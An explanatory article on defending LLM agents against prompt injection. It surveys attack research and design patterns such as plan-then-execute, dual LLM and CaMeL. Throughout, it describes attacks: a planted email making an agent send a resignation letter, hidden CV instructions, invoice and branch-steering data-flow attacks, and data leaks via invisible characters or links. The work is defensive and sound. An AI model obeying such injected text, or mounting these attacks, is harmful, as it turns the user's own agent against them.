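# Design patterns for securing LLM agents against prompt injection

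## Prompt injection and whether the model can be relied on to resist it

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses tool calls to carry out a user's request. A tool call is an action the agent takes through other software, such as reading a calendar or sending an email. The model only produces text. Ordinary code around it finds the tool requests in that text, runs the tools, and adds the results to what the model reads next. This repeats until the task is complete.

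The user's request, the developer's instructions and the output of every tool reach the model as one stretch of text, and anyone who can write part of it can try to give the model orders. A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model depart from its task. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which data typed into a web form runs as a database command.

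OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack found in the company's own testing of its browser agent. An automated attacker planted an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

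The agent used its permissions to read and send mail, and no software bug in the ordinary sense was involved. The problem was that untrusted input led to a consequential action. Untrusted input is any text an attacker could have written, such as an email, a web page, a file or, in some applications, the user's own prompt. A consequential action is one that can harm the system or its surroundings, including by leaking data.

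### Where a defence can sit

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., June 2025) proposes a way to build agents that stay safe even when an injection fools the model. The paper, by fourteen authors from ETH Zurich, IBM, Google and several smaller organisations, first sorts existing defences by where they act.

Model-level defences train or prompt the model to make it less likely to obey injected text. User-level defences ask a person to confirm sensitive actions, which slows the agent down and fails when a tired person approves everything. System-level defences are software around the model, and the paper includes two different approaches in this category, filters and isolation. Filters scan text for injections, often using another LLM, which an attacker may also be able to fool. Isolation limits what the agent can do when it handles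 untrusted input. In a basic form of isolation, the model commits in advance to the tools a task needs, and the controlling software disables the rest.

The design patterns rely mainly on isolation and share one principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. At a minimum, the agent must then be unable to call any tool that could damage the system or expose its secrets. Its written output must not cause the same harm, for instance through an embedded link that sends out private data.

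The principle asks nothing of the model. An agent built on it may still mistake a planted email for an order, but the mistake leads nowhere. The price is generality, since each of the paper's six design patterns rules out some kinds of task. Whether that price is worth paying depends on how far one can trust the model by itself, and here people often merge three claims:

- No present model resists every injection.
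- No model of the present kind can come with a guarantee that it will.
- No model will ever resist well enough for practical purposes.

One successful attack on each present model is enough to show that they are all vulnerable to prompt injection. The claim that models cannot guarantee resistance needs an argument about how they work, and it could be true even if no attack ever succeeded again. Whether models can be relied on in practice depends on how often they fail and how much harm a failure does.

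Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe it is "unlikely" that general-purpose agents can offer meaningful and reliable safety guarantees while agents and defences rely on "the current class of language models". They do not prove this. Their claim concerns agents that should handle arbitrary tasks with powerful tools, so it does not rule out guarantees for narrower agents, and it would not apply to a different kind of model. They base it partly on an analogy with computer vision, where adversarial examples (images altered so that a program misreads them) were still an open problem after more than a decade of research. They accept that better models and better detection may make general-purpose agents safer, but expect such gains to stay heuristic.

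### Attacks on present models

How well a model seems to resist prompt injection depends heavily on the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but they used static attacks, which are fixed in advance, or weak automated ones. Adaptive attacks, which were tuned to each defence and revised in response to how it reacted, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

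Two of the defences rely only on prompting. Spotlighting uses markers to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a standard test set for tool-using agents, static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that built on its own earlier attempts succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A contest with over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

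Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), fixed attacks stopped working on the leading models in mid-2025, which ended the usefulness of static benchmarks. By autumn 2026, human red-teaming (people attacking a system to find its weaknesses) had almost stopped working too. Attacks from the Gray Swan Arena, a public competition, succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The paper tested in November 2026 whether these results meant that prompt injection was no longer a problem, and concluded that it still was.

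The test uses 100 scenarios built from a stock of 249 synthetic tools. In each scenario, the model is partway through a task for the user, and the attacker can insert text into the last tool result the model receives. The attacker tries to get the model to make one particular tool call from an unrelated field. In one scenario, the user is booking a tutoring session and the attacker wants the model to log a set of blood-pressure and heart-rate readings. The attack succeeds only if the model calls that exact tool with practically the right values.

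The injected goals are deliberately harmless. A model that falls for an injected order to delete someone's files might still refuse, because it was trained to treat deleting files as dangerous. A harmless goal gives the model no such reason to refuse, so the test measures only whether it keeps to its user's instructions. For the Gemini models, the team also switched off the safety classifiers and injection defences that normally run outside the model.

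The attackers were sixteen LLM agents in eight teams of two. They shared notes, saw each attempt's score, and had a total of 320 attempts at each scenario. A model counts as resisting a scenario only if every attempt fails. The table gives the percentage of scenarios that each model resisted when the attackers could not see its private reasoning.

| Model under attack | 150 attempts, attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 attempts, attacker Gemini 4 Argon | 320 attempts, attacker Gemini 4 Argon |
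|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon did best by a wide margin, but the attacker still got through in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. The three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) withstood 150 attempts in at most 5% of scenarios. The claim that no present model resists every injection holds for all seven models.

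If the team had tested only with the weaker attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, it would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack. In a separate comparison, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon in only about 3% of scenarios. Only Gemini 4 Argon itself broke the model with any regularity. A perfect score therefore shows only that a model resisted the attackers available on the day of the test, and every new model adds to the supply of good attackers.

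These figures overstate the danger to a finished product, because a real attacker rarely gets hundreds of scored attempts and would also face the product's outer defences. Kurakin and colleagues tested something closer to those conditions. They left all of Google's external defences on around Gemini 3.6 Flash, used GLM-5.3 as the attacker, and allowed 25 queries. The attacker still broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Both the scenarios and the attacker differ from those in the table, so comparing the results doesn't show how much the outer defences contributed.

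The paper argues that steps that seem innocuous, such as logging somebody's heart rate, can add up to harm. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine administration, but together they make a ransomware attack.

### The argument that no guarantee is possible

Experiments cannot show that it is impossible to guarantee a model will resist prompt injection, since the next model might pass every test. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) tried to prove that such a guarantee is impossible.

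A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding. It transforms these embeddings layer by layer into hidden states, which it uses to compute its output. The model uses the same table of embeddings for all text, so the word "send" has the same embedding in the developer's instructions and in an attacker's email, and no tamper-proof tag records which of the two it came from.

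The proof starts with a guessing problem. Suppose someone sees a single representation, an embedding or a hidden state, and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely beforehand. The best possible guesser is wrong with probability

½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie. It is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At TV = 0 the guesser does no better than a coin toss. At TV = 0.98 the error is ½ × 0.02, or 1%. Only at TV = 1 does it disappear.

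The paper next shows that untrusted text influences decisions that matter for security, such as whether to call a tool. Attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions in its input, draws on trusted and untrusted positions alike. A model that ignored untrusted text could not summarise an email. Finally, the paper points out that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can express the same content in endless ways. Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore does not guarantee correct behaviour on other wordings.

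Pant and colleagues conclude from these steps that no mechanism working solely inside the model can guarantee what they call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if its security decisions depend only on what the untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded.

This establishes less than the abstract suggests. For raw embeddings, the overlap follows from the shared vocabulary. For hidden states, which determine the model's decisions, the paper assumes it. The supporting measurements, on the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, use a different measure of distance (maximum mean discrepancy), which can take an intermediate value even when two distributions don't overlap. The measurements are therefore consistent with a TV of 0.98, 0.999999 or 1 at the decisive layers, and a TV of 1 would mean no overlap.

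The step about finite training has a different weakness, in that it applies to anything learned from examples. It shows that a certificate is missing, but not that a failing input exists, let alone that an attacker could find one with a feasible amount of effort. The last lines of the proof nevertheless treat the missing certificate as an actual failure. In the paper's own trial, two small models refused all five injection techniques, and only the wording, length and framing of their replies changed.

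Semantic-faithful control is also not quite the same as resistance to injection, because a model that followed every injected instruction, regardless of encoding, would satisfy the definition.

The theorem is still of some use, since it implies that nobody can derive a guarantee from a model's good behavior in training. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had voiced roughly the same caution a year earlier. The theorem's exclusions matter at least as much as its conclusion. It does not cover architectures that keep instructions and data apart by construction, for example with separate encoders for each, so it does not predict how such models would behave. It also does not cover policy engines, software outside the model that decides whether a tool call goes ahead. The impossibility result therefore does not apply to an agent whose safety depends on such software, even if its model is as easily confused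 as any other.

### Whether resistance could become good enough

Developers and security agencies have avoided promising a complete fix. In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though in the same post it was fairly hopeful about reducing the risk. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, let it test each attack on a simulated copy of the agent, and then trained the agent to resist the attacks that succeeded. It had already shipped one browser model hardened in this way. The company wants users to be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, which falls short of a guarantee because such colleagues sometimes fall for scams too.

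The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a gloomier assessment the same month. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued that the comparison with SQL injection misleads people into expecting a similar fix. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by passing the user's data to the database in a form that it can never run as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction between data and instructions to enforce. Prompt injection may therefore never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them.

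The case for optimism rests on later results. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported, citing Anthropic's figures, that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%. In July, Anthropic said its new Claude Opus 5 had improved more in injection robustness than in any other area of agentic safety. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a fixed collection of attacks from its competitions, it reported that the success rate within 15 attempts had fallen from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

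By September the figure for Claude Fable 5.1 was 1.0%, according to its system card, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks. Other developers' best model scored 9.2%, and most of their models scored between 24% and 53%. The same card reports 4.8% for Opus 5, more than double its July score, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

Models look much less robust under adaptive testing. For the September card, Gray Swan trained an attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 31 scenarios, and still succeeded in 18 when Anthropic's probes inspected tool results for injected instructions before the model acted on them. It succeeded against Opus 5 in 27 scenarios without the probes and 11 with them. Claude Sonnet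 5, with its reasoning switched off, failed in only 7 and 5, so more powerful models are not always more robust. In February, Opus 4.6 had shown no failures in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but its successors did fail in the later test.

Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, which is partly fair. Real attackers seldom know the exact deployment they are targeting, and repeated attempts on one target increase the chance of detection. But they can spread their attempts over many targets by, in an example given in the card, sending the same email to a thousand inboxes. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on the fixed benchmark. Nobody knows whether that rate carries over to real email, but if it did, the message would compromise an average of one in every thousand such agents that read it.

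None of this rules out models becoming reliable enough, and the reliability needed probably differs from one agent to the next. One failure in a thousand may be tolerable in an agent that only drafts replies for a person to check, but it is harder to accept in one that can move money or resign on somebody's behalf. David C proposes that designers assume an injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He suggests that a system may be a poor use for an LLM if it cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation. For other systems, he recommends deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and he refers developers to designs including those of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

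## Patterns that fix the agent's actions or remove text from its context

Before choosing a safeguard, a designer needs to list which inputs an attacker can write and which actions are consequential. Both lists depend on the application, as four of the case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show.

| Application | Inputs an attacker can write | Consequential actions |
|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar assistant | Emails, invitations and attachments | Sending, deleting or hiding messages |
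| Customer service chatbot for a furniture shop | The customer's prompt | Returning or cancelling orders; replies that leak data or embarrass the company |
| SQL agent, which answers questions from databases | The question, and possibly the stored data | Extracting, changing or deleting data; running Python code |
| Medical diagnosis chatbot | The patient's prompt | Replies that misrepresent a doctor's answer |

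Only some of these lists include the user's prompt. The email assistant has the same privileges as its user, who gains nothing by attacking it. The shop's chatbot acts for the company, and a customer may want things the company doesn't. The chatbot's knowledge base holds the shop's own documents, so injections there are unlikely, but adding product reviews would make them more likely.

Some untrusted inputs and risky actions are easy to miss. A tool's name and description also enter the model's context, as *SPA* (2026) notes, so an outside tool supplier can add text to it. A stranger's text, such as a product review, is still untrusted when it arrives through a trusted interface, such as the shop's own software. An email to a colleague could ask them to approve a payment, even though it may look safe because it stays inside the organisation.

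### Action-selector

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the result. Ordinary code runs the action and passes the result straight to the user. A shop's chatbot, for example, might fetch a link to a customer's last order or point them to the page for changing a password. An action can also be a template, such as a prepared database query with a blank for the model to fill in.

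Injections in tool results have no effect, because no tool result reaches the model. A hostile prompt does reach it, but at worst it can make the model pick the wrong action from the set. That is harmless only if every action is safe for anyone who can write a prompt. If an action is a template with a blank for an order number, a customer could enter somebody else's, so the code has to check that the customer owns the order.

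For the furniture shop, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues first consider a classifier that decides whether a prompt is about furniture. An attacker can get past it by putting a furniture question and an unrelated one in the same prompt, since the classifier gives a single verdict on both. Their stricter design uses an allowlist of requests that a well-meaning customer might make. The system computes one embedding for the whole prompt, *a*, and one for each request on the list, *b*, and compares them by cosine similarity:

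cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the prompt is similar enough to a request on the list, the system carries out that request.

An attacker can still write a prompt whose embedding is close to that of an allowed request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because everything on the allowlist is presumably safe to execute. Their argument works if the system executes the stored request. If it instead passes the customer's own wording to a model with tools, the similarity check is only another filter, and any attacker's text that matches an allowed request reaches the model.

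The drawback is that the chatbot refuses legitimate requests its developers didn't foresee. For example, a customer's question about whether a sofa's legs unscrew may not be similar enough to anything on the list. Lowering the similarity threshold would admit more such requests, but would also match more of them to the wrong action.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Response*, evaluated a closely related pattern in customer service for financial institutions. The model proposes one of five services and, where necessary, an object from a closed list, usually an investment fund. Code then checks the proposal against rules and account permissions that the model never sees, and either dispatches the request or stops it, for example by rejecting it or handing it to a person.

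The system reached the correct final outcome in 97.5% of 200 test cases. It let through none of the 166 cases it should have stopped, some of which came from a companion set. A version without the rules picked the right service in 94.0% of cases but reached the right outcome in only 41.0%, so the code provided much of the safety. However, the cases were reconstructions of customers' requests, so they tested for mistakes rather than resistance to attack.

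### Plan-then-execute

The plan-then-execute pattern lets an agent use one step's output in the next, which an agent that never sees results can't do. The model reads the user's request and writes a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. The software then runs the calls in order without changing the list. Results can supply values for later calls, but they can't add a call.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The assistant plans two calls:

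1. `calendar.read(today)`
2. `email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")`

The blank is the body of the email. Suppose an attacker has sent the user an invitation whose description tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The assistant reads this text during the first call and may well treat it as a genuine instruction. But no call in the plan opens the inbox, and the only email goes to John. The attacker still controls the body of that email, and could replace the schedule with a request that John approve a payment, which would reach him from his employee's own account.

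The protection in this example is called control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted input cannot add actions to those planned beforehand. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines it slightly more strictly, requiring the agent to stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The attack on the email's body is a data-flow attack, which corrupts the values used by the planned actions without changing the actions themselves.

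A data-flow attack doesn't need to contain an instruction. If the plan is to pay an invoice, an attacker can put a different bank account number on the invoice. The agent then pays it as the user asked, but sends the money to the wrong person.

What such an attack can achieve depends on which values the plan leaves open. John's address was safe because the assistant knew it when it made the plan. If the user instead says "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", the assistant must infer the recipients from past meetings and emails, some of which an attacker may have written. Replying to an attacker's email is riskier still. If the plan includes a search of the user's recent messages, a hidden injection could make the assistant look for confidential material and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

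Attackers can also exploit conditions in a plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) introduced the term branch steering for attacks that manipulate what an agent observes so that it takes a harmful branch of an approved plan. For example, if a plan is to buy from one seller when an item is in stock there and from another when it isn't, an attacker can choose the seller by faking the stock notice. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) therefore treats data-flow integrity as a separate requirement, meaning that untrusted data must not decide which approved branch runs or set the security-critical details of an action.

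The plan also has to be specific. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the test set of that name, tried an early version in which the model committed to a set of tools but not to particular calls. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many of the users' tasks only required reading data, while the attackers' goals required changing something. In 17% of the test cases, though, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. A file assistant that commits only to the commands for finding and moving files has the same weakness, since an injection can make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

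### What a fixed plan costs

The SQL agent shows what an agent loses when it can't react to what it finds. A user might ask whether product A or B has the better sales outlook. Without the pattern, the agent writes a query, looks at the result, and revises the query or runs another until it decides it has enough data. It also writes Python code to analyse and plot the figures. Anyone who can write to the database can plant an injection in a row the model will read.

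In the secured design, the model writes the query and the analysis code in advance, and only that code touches the data, so an injection in the database can't reach the model. But the model also can't check whether its query answered the question. If the sales table lists orders and the user wanted completed sales, the code will chart orders instead. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the agent to still be able to do the basic task of writing one query and plotting the result. The user's question can still contain an injection that leads the model to write harmful Python, so they also run the code in a sandbox, an environment with only the connections the code needs.

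Losing step-by-step feedback may matter less than it seems. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that plan one call at a time with agents that write a full plan and revise it only when a call fails. On questions over knowledge bases and Wikipedia, planning one call at a time was not consistently more accurate, and full plans generally used a third to half as many input tokens. With Gemini 3 Flash on one set of questions, accuracy was 84.5% with full plans and 69.1% with step-by-step planning. The step-by-step agent often got stuck repeating a call that had just failed.

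This experiment did not test security, and the agents that revised their plans could read earlier tool results. For example, when a database term didn't match, the tool could return the ten nearest candidates. If outsiders can edit the database, those candidates might contain an injection, and the planner would read it.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to give the planner feedback about failures without showing it the data. The paper's web agent, Baya, writes its plan as a Python program, a more general form of planning that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call code-then-execute. If the program fails, the planner receives a restricted error message and may try again up to three times. The message can indicate that a search filter doesn't exist, but it must not repeat anything stored on the website. A similar message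 could inform a SQL agent that its query failed, but not that the query returned the wrong kind of sales.

Baya, which commits to a plan in advance, completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks. An agent that chose each step after seeing the last result completed 66.7% with the same interfaces and guidance, so planning in advance did not reduce utility here. On a set of 84 prompt injection attacks, none succeeded against Baya and 16.2% succeeded against the other agent, but Chow and colleagues left data-flow attacks out of scope. Baya took 327 seconds, compared with 87 for the other agent, and the team had to build the interface to each website by hand.

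The pattern doesn't fit tasks such as "read my emails and complete all the action items", because the actions depend on the emails and can't be planned in advance. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, examined the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, and found none of this type. A fixed program could complete every task, and 81% wouldn't need a model while the program ran. These results assume complete, trusted interfaces, which websites often lack. The existing interface of the benchmark's forum, for example, supports only a third of the forum tasks. The results are also weak evidence of how often real users ask an agent to deal with their inbox.

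### Context-minimization

Plan-then-execute relies on the request being trustworthy. If the user is the attacker, their request determines the plan, and the software carries it out. An honest user can cause the same problem by pasting text from a malicious website into the request.

Another agent can also put injected text into the request from which an agent makes its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each of which fixed its plan before reading untrusted data, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained an injection. A coordinating agent then included the summary in its instruction to the agent that sends messages. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request and planned an extra email to send the applicants' data to an outside address.

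Context-minimization is meant to stop injections in the user's prompt. The model turns the prompt into a limited request, such as a database query. The system then deletes the prompt, and the model writes its reply from what remains. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds an injection meant to obtain a large discount. The model translates the prompt into a query for the latest offers. When it writes the quote, its context contains the offers but not the customer's instructions about the price.

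The programmer Simon Willison, in a 2025 blog post about the patterns, found this one slightly confusing. He understood it to work if the returned data cannot include any text from the original prompt. The three versions of the medical diagnosis chatbot show why that condition matters. The chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, looks for an answer in a database, asks a doctor if it finds none, and then explains the answer to the patient. The database and the doctor are trusted, but a patient might try to make the chatbot say something false or offensive in the doctor's name.

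The simplest version deletes the patient's prompt before the model writes its explanation, but keeps the model's summary of the symptoms. The explanation therefore can't account for anything the summary left out. An injection can also survive in the summary, because the model writes it as free text with the prompt still in its context. A doctor who reads the summary might notice the injection, unless it consists of invisible characters, but no doctor reads the summary when the answer comes from the database.

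A stronger version also removes the summary from the model's context. The model then explains the diagnosis from trusted text alone, so the patient can't make it attribute false statements to the doctor. But the explanation also can't respond to anything the patient said, such as a worry about a particular symptom. The patient can still distort the summary that goes to the doctor or the database, and so affect the diagnosis.

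The last version forces the summary into a fixed structure with no open-ended text, such as symptoms chosen from a list and a duration in days. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that this prevents the summary from containing an injection. A patient can still enter false symptoms, but could lie to a human doctor just as easily. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the design to keep most of its usefulness if symptoms fit a rigid format. A patient whose pain matches nothing on the list would be worse off than with free text.

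Even when the reply contains only trusted text, a prompt can influence which text the patient sees. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by showing relevant passages from the official leaflet. Every sentence shown comes from the leaflet, but an injection in the question could make the model leave out the warning about who must not take the drug.

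## Patterns that confine untrusted text to a model without tools

Plan-then-execute lets the model with tools read untrusted text and relies on the fixed plan to limit the damage. Three other patterns have a separate model without tools read the text instead. An injection can still manipulate that model, but the model can only return an answer. Safety then depends on what form the answer may take and how the rest of the system uses it.

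### LLM map-reduce

The LLM map-reduce pattern is named after a way of splitting a large computation across many machines. In the map step, the software starts one isolated model for each document, and each model returns a restricted value, such as yes or no. The reduce step combines these values.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model read all the files and also sent the email, instructions in a hostile file could make it send other files to the attacker. If a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, a hostile file can at most be mistaken for an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a fake invoice.

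The reduce step can be ordinary code that tolerates a few false values, or an LLM with tools if software first checks the values, for instance that each is a number. In the invoice example, an LLM writes and sends the final email. It has to attach the matching files without reading them, because otherwise instructions in the hostile file could also reach a model that can send email.

Recruitment shows how much difference isolation makes. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and one of them hides an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white page. This threat is realistic. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of roughly 200,000 real CVs.

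If one model reads all 200 CVs together and ranks them, the hidden text can affect every position. It can contain instructions to put its author first, ignore everyone who worked for a certain company, or reverse the list. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes earlier work in which text in one document made a model comparing several documents break its ranking instructions and promote that document. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), an injected instruction raised one CV among equally good ones by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek-V3.2, weak candidates in a mixed pool gained 6.5 places.

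In the map-reduce design, an LLM first writes the scoring criteria without seeing any CV. A separate model then scores each CV from 0 to 100, and code sorts the scores. Suppose the hostile CV deserves 40 points and 150th place, but gets the model to give it 100. It moves to the top, and 149 candidates each drop one place. If the recruiter interviews the top ten, one honest candidate loses an interview. But the other 199 scores don't change, and the attacker can't choose which candidate is displaced.

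Isolation does little against false claims, because reading each CV separately doesn't make a model better at spotting an invented degree. More than 90% of the injected prompts that Zhang and colleagues found contained no explicit instruction. Invented qualifications can work better than commands, because many screening systems extract facts such as years of experience before they score anything.

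*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tests a different defence, which puts markers around the CV and tells the screening model to treat everything between them as data. Attacks changed the result for all 72 injected CVs without the defence and for none with it. However, the screener was a rule-based simulation programmed to ignore commands between the markers, so the defence's success follows from the set-up. Barach acknowledges that such markers are only partly effective with real models. The study does not test map-reduce, because it scores CVs one at a time and never compares this with reading them together. Under map-reduce, the other 199 scores stay the same because the model calls that produce them never include the hostile text. An experiment is needed only to measure how far a hostile CV can raise its own score.

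When several documents concern the same item, code can also limit how much each one affects the result. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built a shopping agent in which an isolated model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The agent receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews. One false 10 among twenty reviews hardly moves the median, but an attacker who writes eleven of the twenty can control it.

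### Dual LLM

Some tasks need free text, such as an email address, rather than a score. For these, Simon Willison proposed a more general design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged LLM plans the task and can call tools, but never reads untrusted input. A quarantined LLM reads the untrusted input and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the privileged LLM only the variables' names.

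Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged LLM requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged LLM asks for Bob's address from `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and passes the question to the quarantined LLM.
3. The quarantined LLM returns an address. The controller stores it as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged LLM only that the step is complete.
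4. The privileged LLM requests an email to `$VAR2` with a reminder it has written itself.
5. The controller replaces `$VAR2` with the address and sends the email.

If the email also contains an order to delete the inbox, only the quarantined LLM reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. But an injection can still make the quarantined LLM return the attacker's address as Bob's. Here the attacker receives a harmless reminder. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses a worse case, in which the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and the attacker receives it instead. Willison had not noticed this flaw in his design until the CaMeL paper described it.

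Text shown to the user is also a risk. A summary could include instructions to paste a block of encoded private data into a website, or a link that leaks the data. In his original post, Willison wanted assistants to show only links that match an approved list. He called the whole solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged LLM would undo the protection.

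The pattern also helps with a task that map-reduce leaves open. A recruiter may want a written summary of the ten best candidates, but a model that reads those ten CVs together will also read the hostile CV, whose manipulated score of 100 points puts it in the top ten. In the design by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the privileged LLM instead writes a template, such as a sentence comparing two candidates' years of experience, and a program to calculate the difference. Separate quarantined LLMs extract the years from each CV. A candidate can still lie about their experience, so it helps if the summary cites the passage each figure came from.

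### Code-then-execute and CaMeL

In code-then-execute, the pattern that Baya follows, the privileged LLM writes its plan as a program. The program can call a quarantined LLM like any other function. The main example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025 and which adds protection against the swapped address. Its program for Bob's reminder would look roughly like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
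address = quarantined_llm("Find Bob's address", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, body="See you at the meeting tomorrow")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records each value's sources and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Values derived from others inherit their records. Here `address` comes from `email`, which an outsider may have written, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too. Requiring the quarantined LLM to return text in the form of an email address doesn't make the result trustworthy, because an attacker's address has the same form.

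*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rule for systems that track who may read each value. When a program combines two values, only people who may read both may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their records. A policy for sending email might require that the recipient be trusted and allowed to read everything in the message. Bob's address came from an untrusted email, so the reminder goes out only if the user already trusts the address or approves it.

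The policy does not distinguish a forged address for Bob from a genuine new one. Both would have the same origin and lead to the same question, so the user has to know which is right. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked with application security for two decades, says that relying on users for this makes him deeply nervous.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a security alert and then disconnects the affected computer, a step that needs approval. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL blocks the disconnection only after the system has run all the earlier steps. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it starts.

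Like other fixed plans, CaMeL's program can't add new actions based on what it reads, such as the ten items on a to-do list in an email. FIDES, the system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is more flexible. Its planner may open a variable and read the contents, but from then on the system treats the planner's decisions as untrusted, and its policies block consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent on top of FIDES that can ask the user to vouch for the email before the planner reads it, so the user answers one question instead of approving ten actions. However, the email then loses its untrusted label, so if the user overlooks an injection hidden in the text, the planner will read it and the policies won't block the resulting actions.

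### How much a restricted answer can carry

The dual LLM pattern has always let the privileged LLM see one kind of output from a quarantined LLM, a choice from a fixed list that software has checked. If the list has N values, an attacker can pass at most log₂ N bits of information through each answer.

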